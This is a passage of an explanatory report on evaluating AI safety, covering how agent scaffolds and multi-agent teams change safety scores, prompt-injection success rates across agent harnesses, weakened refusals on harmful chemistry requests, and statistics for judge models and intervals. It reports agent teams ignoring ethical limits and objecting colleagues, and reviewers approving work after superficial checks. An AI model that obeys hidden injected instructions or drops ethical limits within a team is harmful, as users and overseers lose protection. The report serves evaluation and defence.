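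All six models scored lower on BBQ with the aggressive instruction than with direct calls, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Mistral lost 44 points on the items whose passage states the answer. Across the models, the share of "unknown" replies to such items rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, as one would expect if the reviewer were rejecting answers too readily. The minimal instruction used the same number of calls but changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, so the aggressive wording appears to cause most of the drop.

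On TruthfulQA, where a suspicious reviewer is useful, the aggressive instruction raised the scores of all six models by 0.4 to 18.7 points. The evidence that the wording caused the gains is weaker here, because the extra calls themselves may have helped. Llama 4 gained the most, rising from 69.0% to 87.7%, but it reached 79.3% with the minimal instruction. Gringras did not run the statistical tests planned for this experiment and treats the results as descriptive.

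Adding a third agent may limit the harm. In a small test built with CrewAI, a commercial framework for agent teams, an adjudicator reviewed the bias checker's changes on 150 BBQ items. It reversed 26 of 29 wrong corrections and introduced no new errors. Accuracy was 88.7% with three agents and 80.7% with two, although Gringras cautions that the reversals may not account for the whole difference.

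### How far the results reach

The multi-agent arm of the study is small. It uses one model in two roles, with a single revision, so it cannot show what happens when ten agents negotiate or when a weak model reviews a strong one's work. Map-reduce adds more calls, but these also go to one model, and the workers exchange no messages.

None of the ReAct loop's tools reached beyond the prompt. A deployed agent might read email, browse the web or run code, each of which gives it new ways to do harm. The loop's near-zero effect is therefore weak evidence about agents with real tools. Gringras also tried three production frameworks on BBQ, but with only 50 items per configuration. OpenAI's Agents SDK scored 6 points below direct calls, a difference of three items. A map-reduce chain in LangChain lost 4 points, whereas Gringras's own version lost 28 on the same items with the same model. Two scaffolds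 with the same name can therefore behave very differently, in this case because LangChain passes the original question to its workers.

Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the testing pipeline and was also one of the models tested, so the prompts and answer-reading rules may suit it better than the other models. Leaving Opus out shrinks the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small losses from the other two scaffolds are no longer distinguishable from zero. Opus had the largest loss under map-reduce, which is evidence against simple favouritism, but only a pipeline built with a different model could rule out subtler effects.

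### Other scaffolds, tools and models

Several other 2026 studies hold the model fixed and change the scaffold, which many of them call a harness. None reuses Gringras's items and designs, so they test the general claim but not the particular numbers.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both directly and through five scaffolds built for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any reply was harmful. For GPT-5.2, the failure rate on plainly worded requests rose from 2% without a scaffold to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent, but stayed at 2% in STELLA. For the newer GPT-6-Luna, no scaffold raised the rate. Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so only the large changes are informative. The experiment does not identify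 which part of a scaffold weakens refusals.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated versions of the kinds of tools that Gringras left out, such as messaging, payments and lasting memory. Each of the 128 cases combined an ordinary task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to read. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the four models tested in all three scaffolds.

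| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

DeepSeek and GLM look equally vulnerable in OpenClaw, but in Hermes the attacks succeed almost three times as often against DeepSeek as against GLM. MiniMax is the safest of the four models in OpenClaw and Hermes, and GLM is the safest in Nanobot. Kimi is the most vulnerable in all three scaffolds, though only barely in Hermes. GLM completed 93% to 97% of the ordinary tasks in every scaffold, so it did not become safer by doing less work. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that the choice of scaffold affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

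### Larger teams and mixed models

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the main study with more agents. The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to one agent and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits. These tasks were based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a policy for treating suspected sepsis. Each task had a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1.

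With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher on business than the single agent and 0.48 lower on ethics. The single agent refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained when Shen and colleagues left refusals out. Human raters, who did not know which system had written each proposal, also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

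Transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended to ignore ethical limits that nobody had written into their part of the task. Agents that objected had little influence, because colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers often approved work after running existing tests, without checking for conflicts with their own code. Warnings from honest agents did reduce cheating in Vaid's experiments, so whether an objection helps may depend on whether the scaffold makes other agents read it.

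Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different structures. The ethics gap did not depend strongly on the structure, but depended much more on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because the newer model improved the single agent and the team equally. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. A newer model may therefore remove a harm of teamwork in one task but not in another.

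There is less evidence on teams that mix models. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer, including pairs in which one model plans and another carries out the actions on screen. It reports that putting a safety-trained model into a multi-agent framework consistently raised the rate of harmful outcomes compared with using the model alone.

### What to record about a configuration

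A score is of little use to others if they can't tell which system produced it. The audit *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) grew out of two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on a coding benchmark differed by about ten points. One report had used the official agent loop and the other a custom one. The official loop had since changed, and the auditors could not easily tell which version the first report had used.

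A report should describe the scaffold as well as name it, because small design choices alter what the model knows. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) divides a scaffold into five components: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, which actions the scaffold blocks, how it repairs errors and what it logs. If a command would fail, one scaffold may run it and show the agent the error, while another may block it and report only that it was blocked. The agent then forms different beliefs about the task, and Yi and Song found that success or failure on the task often does not reveal such differences.

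The record should also state whether the scaffold or the model makes each decision. A scaffold that automatically retries failed steps and submits the result can give a weak model and a strong one the same score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore calls a score "not interpretable" unless it is reported with the division of work between scaffold and model. Some scaffolds cannot run certain test cases at all. *HarnessSafe* (2026) leaves such cases unscored, since counting them as safe would raise a scaffold's safety score for lacking a feature.

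The following list combines these recommendations with problems that came up in practice.

| Part | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version, provider and dates of use, for every role | Gringras called one model as "mistral-large-latest", a name that can later refer to a newer model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (the randomness setting), seed, reasoning mode and output limit | GPT-5.2 does not accept a temperature, so the six models could not have identical settings |
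| Prompts | Full text for each role, and whether it goes in the system prompt or the user's message | A benchmark's strict system prompt disabled one scaffold in all ten of Gringras's trials |
| Structure | Code version, number of agents, what each one receives, number of rounds and stopping rule | LangChain's map-reduce lost 4 points where Gringras's lost 28 |
| Control | Whether the scaffold or the model decides to retry, skip or submit | Automatic retries can hide differences between models |
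| Tools and environment | Tools, permissions, network access, starting files and memory | Bai and colleagues reset all of these before each run, so that one attack could not affect the next |
| Scoring | Rule, judge model, and treatment of failed and unsupported cases | Gemini gave unreadable answers 3.0% of the time through one provider and 0.6% through two others |

The actual run may differ from the plan, so the evaluator should also keep the logs of every call. The logs show which model answered, how many calls used a tool and whether each agent received its instructions. Gringras recommends checking directly that the instructions arrived, because an instruction in the opening prompt may never reach the workers.

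Lee and colleagues advise repeating the safety test whenever the model, instructions, tools or coordination between calls change. They also advise testing the bare model each time to determine whether the scaffold caused a weakness or the model already had it. Gringras's follow-up suggests a useful third arm, which makes the same number of calls with neutral instructions. If the full system does worse than this arm, the instructions are probably at fault, and rewording them is easier than redesigning the system.

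## Scoring the output: question format, judge models and their errors

The scoring procedure can make two configurations appear to differ in safety when they don't, or hide a real difference. A score depends on the required answer format and on the code or judge model that labels the answer safe or unsafe. Scaffolds can interfere with both by dropping part of the question before it reaches a worker or by producing longer replies that the scorer mislabels.

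### The same questions with and without options

Gringras measured the effect of format by giving five of the six models (all but Gemini) 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form left out the options and let the model answer in its own words. Each model answered both forms of every question twice, once through a direct call and once through a scaffold that gave three workers the full question and combined their answers. This produced 220 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 4,400 records.

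| Questions | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

MMLU tests academic knowledge and is used here as a capability benchmark. Removing the answer options therefore made the models look both safer and less capable. The scaffold made almost no difference. In multiple-choice form, direct calls and the scaffold each gave 772 good answers out of 1,100. In open-ended form, direct calls gave 843 and the scaffold gave 837.

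The format can also change which model looks safest. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus leads by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form.

These gaps do not isolate the effect of format, because the scorer changed with it. Code read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice replies, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved identically in both formats. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ replies found no undeserved passes, but Opus 4.6 did the audit and was not blinded to what it was checking. The same judge graded the open-ended replies to the questions about AI, where the gap was close to zero, but with only ten items the 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. The +19.6 is best read as the combined effect of changing the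 format and the scorer. Human graders who did not know the purpose of the comparison could show how much of it comes from the judge.

There are also reasons to expect format to have a real effect. A multiple-choice sycophancy question displays the answer that would please the user, whereas the open-ended form requires the model to produce that answer itself. On MMLU, options help a model recognise an answer it could not have recalled. Some of the MMLU gap is an artefact, though, because three questions referred to options that the open-ended form had removed. Excluding them reduces the gap for direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

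Gringras recommends reporting both formats. An evaluator who can test only one should choose the format closest to the system's real use, which for most assistants is open-ended.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Map-reduce changes the question format partway through a run. Gringras recorded the prompts of 150 map-reduce runs and searched them for answer options. The options appeared in 75 of the prompts to the call that splits up the question (some questions had no options), but in only 8 of the 423 prompts to workers. The workers answered in their own words, and the reducer had to match their reports to a letter.

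This matching step may explain why map-reduce lowered scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA even though removing the options raised them in the format experiment. In the format experiment, a judge read each free answer directly, whereas map-reduce used the free answers to make a multiple-choice decision.

Gringras tested whether the missing options caused the loss by adding them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

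| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

With map-reduce, Opus lost 32 safe answers, and restoring the answer options recovered 29 of them (91%). The recovered shares are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2. The extra instruction may also have contributed. Llama 4's loss must have another cause, because restoring the options recovered none of it.

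Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused the drop in any model's score under map-reduce. On a similar set of 200 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning within a single call changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

Restoring the lettered options recovers part of the loss, and that part is mostly an artifact of the test, since users rarely supply such options. But a worker that doesn't receive the options can just as easily not receive a warning or a condition in a real request, which is another reason to check the logs for what each worker received.

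### Reading replies with code

Code can score multiple-choice replies cheaply and consistently, but small details of the scoring rule can change the results substantially. Llama 4 tends to discuss several options before choosing one, so Gringras's code took the last valid letter in the reply instead of the first. This raised Llama's BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%.

In Gringras's trial of commercial agent frameworks, the program that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options. No system ever chose "unknown" as a result, and bias appeared to have increased dramatically. As with the misread pronoun "I" described earlier, the bug was found only when someone read the prompts and replies.

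Evaluators also need a rule for scoring replies with no readable answer. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 14.7 points when unreadable replies counted as unsafe, but by 10.7 points when Gringras left them out. The scaffold had raised the share of unreadable replies from 0.3% to 5.7%. A deployer may care about the larger loss, since an unreadable answer is a failure for the user, but only the smaller loss concerns the content of the answers. Evaluators can report both figures by adding one column to the results table.

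Code is much less reliable at recognising refusals. In an earlier version of the study, Gringras used a keyword classifier, which searches replies for set phrases. Agents often reason at length before they refuse, and the classifier can mistake that reasoning for partial compliance. When Gringras scored the same replies with a judge model, four of five exploratory findings changed.

| Finding | Keyword classifier | Judge model |
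|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 pp | −13.7 pp |
| Change in a three-way agreement measure | −28.6 pp | 0.0 pp |
| Change in DeepSeek's caution on borderline requests | −14.2 pp | +3.6 pp |
| Sub-calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Patterns of refusal within the scaffold | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

Only the first finding fully held up under the judge. The keyword results would have suggested that scaffolds weaken safety in several ways at once, but most of those apparent effects were artifacts of the classifier. This comparison assumes that the judge scores more accurately than the classifier, which is reasonable here but needs its own evidence.

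### What the judge model reads

An evaluator has to decide whether the judge reads only the final answer or the whole exchange between agents, because the choice can change the result. In a pilot with clearly harmful questions, Gringras found that DeepSeek's sub-calls refused 0.66 times as often as its final answers. On borderline questions, the ratio was between 0.06 and 0.10 for the three models tested. Judging only the final answers would therefore give a much higher refusal rate than judging the sub-calls.

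A small number of refusals inside the system does not prove harm, because a worker may have received a harmless sub-question. The judge model found leaked information in 18 of 407 sub-calls, but those leaks matter if a log or another agent can expose them.

Blinding is difficult when the judge reads the whole exchange. Blinding means hiding from the judge which configuration produced a reply, so that knowing an answer has been through a critic, for example, can't affect the verdict. Before judging, Gringras replaced the labels with random identifiers and removed the written reasoning, signs of the scaffold and anything that identified the model. A full record can't be cleaned like this, because the messages between agents are signs of the scaffold. A practical compromise is to score final answers blind when comparing configurations, and to score the full records separately for harm inside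 the system. The judge's error rates may differ between the two tasks, so each needs its own check against human labels.

### How far judges agree

A common check is to have a second judge score some of the same replies. The plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead when most replies are safe. Suppose two judges each label 90% of replies safe. If they assigned those labels at random, they would both say "safe" 81% of the time and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of replies by luck. Cohen's kappa removes this component:

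kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges agree on 90% of replies, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Gringras had GPT-5.2 rescore 200 replies, 50 from each benchmark. It matched the original verdict on 179 of the 198 that could be compared, for an overall kappa of 0.79. Kappa was 0.95 on TruthfulQA, 0.93 on BBQ, 0.78 on sycophancy and 0.49 on the refusal items from XSTest and OR-Bench. Agreement was easier to reach on the first three, because code had produced the original verdicts by comparing a letter with an answer key. Only the refusal items required a judge to decide whether a reply amounted to a refusal, and the two judges often differed on them.

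A larger check on the refusal items found higher agreement. Opus 4.6 agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 94.7% of 3,451 records, a kappa of 0.86. Excluding Opus's own replies barely changed the kappa (0.88), so the agreement did not depend on Opus grading its own work. The GPT-5.2 sample, which had a kappa of 0.49, was small and weighted towards long replies, which may explain part of the gap. The gap also suggests that agreement on typical replies can overstate agreement on the long ones that agents produce.

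Two judges can make the same mistake, so agreement between them does not establish accuracy. The evaluator needs human labels to estimate the true rate of unsafe behaviour.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate. **Sensitivity** is the share of truly unsafe episodes that the judge flags as unsafe. **Specificity** is the share of truly safe episodes that it passes as safe. The flagged episodes are therefore a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

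observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate on one side gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to judge models.

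Suppose a judge flags 12% of 500 episodes as unsafe, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.8%. The judge flagged 60 episodes, of which about 37 were unsafe and 23 were false alarms, and it missed about 7 unsafe episodes.

This judge overestimates the unsafe rate when the true rate is below 25%, because false alarms on the many safe episodes outnumber misses. For example, it would flag 5% of the episodes of a perfectly safe system. When the true rate is above 25%, misses outnumber false alarms and the judge underestimates the unsafe rate.

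The corrected rate needs a wider interval, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Let p be the observed rate, n the number of episodes, t the corrected rate, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of unsafe and safe examples with human labels. The formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues is then

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

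With 100 human labels of each kind, the three terms under the square root are 0.000211, 0.000396 and 0.000010. The square root of their sum is 0.0248, and dividing by 0.80 gives 0.0310. The 95% interval is 8.8% plus or minus 6.1 percentage points, or 2.7% to 14.8%. The uncorrected interval, 12% plus or minus 2.8 percentage points, is less than half as wide and centred on the wrong value. For small samples, Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which here gives an interval of about 1% to 14%.

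Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, since nearly all episodes are safe and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects every safe episode. Running ten times as many episodes would only reduce the margin from 6.1 to 5.1 points. Keeping 500 episodes but dividing the same 200 labels into 170 safe and 30 unsafe examples would reduce it to 5.3. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

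Unsafe examples can be hard to find. At a true rate of 8.8%, someone would have to label over 1,100 random episodes to find 100 unsafe ones. Labeling only the episodes that the judge flagged would leave out every unsafe episode it missed, so its sensitivity would look perfect. Examples from another source avoid this problem only if the judge has the same error rates on them as on the system's own episodes.

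In simulations with a judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The correction assumes that the human labels are right, a strong assumption for safety questions on which people disagree.

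### When human labels alone do better

If people must label 200 episodes to check the judge, the evaluator could calculate the unsafe rate directly from those labels. This would be more precise in the example, where a random sample of 200 episodes with a true unsafe rate of 8.8% gives a margin of error of 3.9 points, compared with 6.1 points for the corrected judge.

A method called PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels and the judge together. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

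estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the new episodes − judge's rate on the human-labelled episodes)

The human labels give the starting estimate, and the judge's verdicts on many more episodes adjust it. The weight on this adjustment, λ, minimises the variance of the estimate. It falls towards zero when the judge is poor, which leaves the rate from the human labels alone. The table gives the 95% margin each method would have with the judge from the example and 200 human labels on random episodes.

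| Method | Judge scores 500 other episodes | Judge scores an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.9 pp | ±3.9 pp |
| Correction formula | ±5.4 pp | ±4.0 pp |
| PPI++ | ±3.2 pp | ±2.8 pp |

Here, a fairly good judge with the correction formula is never quite as precise as the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same with real judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model replies. Human labels alone would have been more precise than any of the seven corrected judges they tested. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for the judge, the corrected judge could do better.

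Unlike PPI++, the correction formula remains valid when the share of unsafe episodes differs between the human-labelled set and the new episodes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An evaluator could then label one set and reuse it for later batches. PPI++ needs labelled episodes that resemble the new ones. It is the better choice for a single evaluation with fresh random labels, which meet that requirement.

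### Using one judge to compare two systems

Reusing a judge's error rates from one system is risky when comparing it with another. Suppose a direct call and a scaffold both have a true unsafe rate of 8.8%, but the scaffold's long replies lower the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge would flag 12% of the direct calls and 16.6% of the scaffold's episodes. Correcting both with the error rates measured on direct calls gives 8.8% and 14.5%, so the correction increases the false difference from 4.6 to 5.7 points.

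Fiedler found a severe case in real data. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The correction made the estimate less accurate, and a reader could not have detected the error from the interval.

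The cause was visible in Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It is also the denominator of the correction formula, so a small value magnifies every error. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval became too wide to be useful, from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

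A difference in J can warn that a shared correction is misleading, but the lack of a clear difference does not show that the correction is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet Gemma still came out worse under the shared correction. Fiedler therefore asks for separate human labels for each system. For multi-agent systems, this requires people to label some of each scaffold's outputs, even when the underlying model is the same. Fiedler also asks that reports give the sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and state whether the systems share a calibration set.

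Kaplan (2026) is more optimistic. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan compares a model before and after further training, and argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same both times. The formula for the observed rate partly supports this, because false alarms cancel when error rates are constant, but the observed difference is J times the true one. A judge with a J of 0.8 would show a true 10-point change as 8 points. In the biology data the errors were not constant, and a new scaffold may change the style of the replies more than further training does.

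Kaplan's null test checks the whole procedure by running the same configuration twice and comparing the results as if they came from two systems. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much noise to expect. In Kaplan's tests of two small models, most of that noise came from variation in the models' answers, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better judge. The null test can't detect whether a judge treats two scaffolds differently, because both runs use the same scaffold.

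### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

When an evaluator needs to show that the unsafe rate is below a fixed tolerance, an imperfect judge can give false reassurance. If a system's true unsafe rate is 10%, a judge that misses half of the unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones would flag only 6.8% of all episodes.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the tolerance into the rate at which the judge would flag a system exactly at that tolerance, then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. With a tolerance of 10%, the judge from the earlier example would flag such a system 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 13% of the time. The standard error, which includes the uncertainty from the human labels, is 2.5 points. The limit for passing is set 1.645 standard errors lower, at 8.9%, to keep the risk of passing an unsafe system at about 5%. The system in the example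 fails because the judge flagged it 12% of the time, even though its corrected rate of 8.8% is below the tolerance. It would pass with a tolerance of 15%, where the limit is 12.8%.

A system can fail this test because the evidence is too weak, so failing does not show that it is unsafe. Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and a model's replies to risky prompts, and the rate of wrongly passed systems stayed near 5%. The method passed more of the systems that deserved to pass than a test based on the human labels alone when the judge was good, but it passed fewer when the judge was poor, and tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than both.

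The 5% risk is approximate, and the approximation is least accurate when failures are rare or there are very few human labels. The 5% figure also assumes that the evaluator chose the judge in advance. Trying several judges or prompts on the labelled set and keeping the best would make the error rates look lower than they are, so Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge with a separate set of labels.

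## Putting an interval on one safety rate

For a system that rarely fails, the Wilson interval is a better default than the textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A test with no failures still needs an upper limit on the failure rate. The interval applies only to inputs like the ones tested, which is a serious restriction when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Which rate the interval is for

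An evaluator first has to choose between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms for NIST.

Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because it has two sources of chance error. Let xᵢ be the probability that the system behaves safely on item i. Miller splits the variance of the average score over n items, each run once, into two parts:

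variance = ( variance of xᵢ across items + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) ) / n

The first part comes from which items happened to be in the benchmark, and the second from randomness in the system's answers. Only the second matters for accuracy on the benchmark itself, because its items are fixed.

In Miller's example, the xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the two parts 1/12 and 1/6. With 250 items run once each, the 95% margin is 5.1 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 6.2 for generalized accuracy. Running each item four times reduces the margins to 2.5 and 4.4 points. With unlimited runs, the margin for benchmark accuracy would shrink to zero, but the margin for generalized accuracy would not fall below 3.6 points, because repeating the same items provides no information about other items.

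The balance between the two parts varies from test to test. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about data tables, the models were more consistent on each question than on a task about logical fallacies, but their scores varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore narrow the generalized interval less for the table problems.

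Most safety claims are about generalized accuracy, but benchmark accuracy suits narrower questions, such as whether an update made the system worse on a fixed set of regression tests. The choice of measure can change the conclusion, because NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Computing the interval for 3 failures in 100

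The following methods apply to generalized accuracy when each item is run once and the items are independent. Repeated runs and related items need clustered standard errors or hierarchical models. Let k be the number of unsafe episodes, n the total number of episodes, p = k/n the observed rate and z = 1.96. The example system had 3 unsafe episodes in 100.

The normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, is the method from the start of this report:

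p ± z √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 3 failures in 100 items, the normal-approximation formula gives a 95% interval of −0.3% to 6.3%. A failure rate can't be negative, but with 100 items the lower end is negative whenever the count is 1, 2 or 3. The formula assumes that the error is symmetric and calculates the standard error from the observed rate. If the system happened to fail less often than usual, both the observed rate and the standard error are too low.

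The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The evaluator draws 100 episodes at random from the 100 observed, putting each one back after drawing it, and records the unsafe rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded rates form the interval, here 0% to 7%. The method can only reuse observed outcomes, so three failures provide little information for estimating the interval.

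The Wilson interval tests each possible true rate in turn. It keeps a rate if the observed 3% lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. A true rate of 8.5% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so an observed 3% is just close enough. Solving for the two most extreme rates that pass gives

( k + z²/2 ) / ( n + z² ) ± z / ( n + z² ) × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 )

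or 1.0% to 8.5%. Since z² is close to 4, the centre is roughly what one would get by adding two unsafe and two safe episodes to the data. The Agresti–Coull interval does exactly that and then applies the normal formula, as Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true rate at which 3 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would. In terms of the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, the ends are

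lower = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1), upper = 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The resulting interval is 0.6% to 8.5%. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage (the share of repeated studies whose interval contains the true rate) whatever the true rate is. The guarantee usually makes the interval wider than 95% coverage requires.

The last method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The interval runs from the posterior's 2.5% point to its 97.5% point, here 1.1% to 8.4%. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range, a claim the other methods do not justify.

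| Method | 3 unsafe in 100 | 0 unsafe in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.3% to 6.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.7% to 8.9% | −0.3% to 1.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Beta posterior | 1.1% to 8.4% | 0.0% to 1.5% |

### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends the normal approximation for any evaluation with many questions, and regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling or the statistic is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) disagree in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for each. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval from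 the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The bootstrap also fell short, while the Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95%.

Much of the shortfall in coverage comes from datasets where every item is safe or every item is unsafe. When all true rates are equally likely, so are all counts from 0 to n, and the chance of such a dataset is 2/(n + 1), which is 50% with 3 items, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. The normal interval has zero width in those datasets, so it misses the true rate. At 100 items, the interval must have covered the true rate in about 94.4% of the other datasets to reach 92.5% overall. Miller's formula therefore comes close to the intended 95% coverage at 100 items, on average, when the system passes some items and fails others.

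Safety evaluators rarely work with an average case, however, because the systems they test usually have low failure rates. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 3% and the test has 100 items. Under the binomial distribution, the normal interval would contain the true rate only 80% of the time, compared with 97% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper–Pearson. Most of the normal interval's misses make the system look safer than it is, because 19% of tests record zero or one failure, which puts the interval's upper end below 3%.

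The number of failures matters more than the number of items when choosing an interval formula. With 73 safe episodes in 250, as in the sycophancy example, the normal interval is 23.6% to 34.8% and the Wilson interval is 23.9% to 35.1%, so Miller is right that the simple formula is adequate. With 3 failures in 2,500, the normal interval is −0.02% to 0.26% and the Wilson interval is 0.04% to 0.35%. When failures are rare, the objection by Bowyer and colleagues therefore applies to benchmarks much larger than the "few hundred" data points in their full title. They reject any fixed cutoff and note that the better methods do no worse on large samples, which is a good reason to use Wilson throughout.

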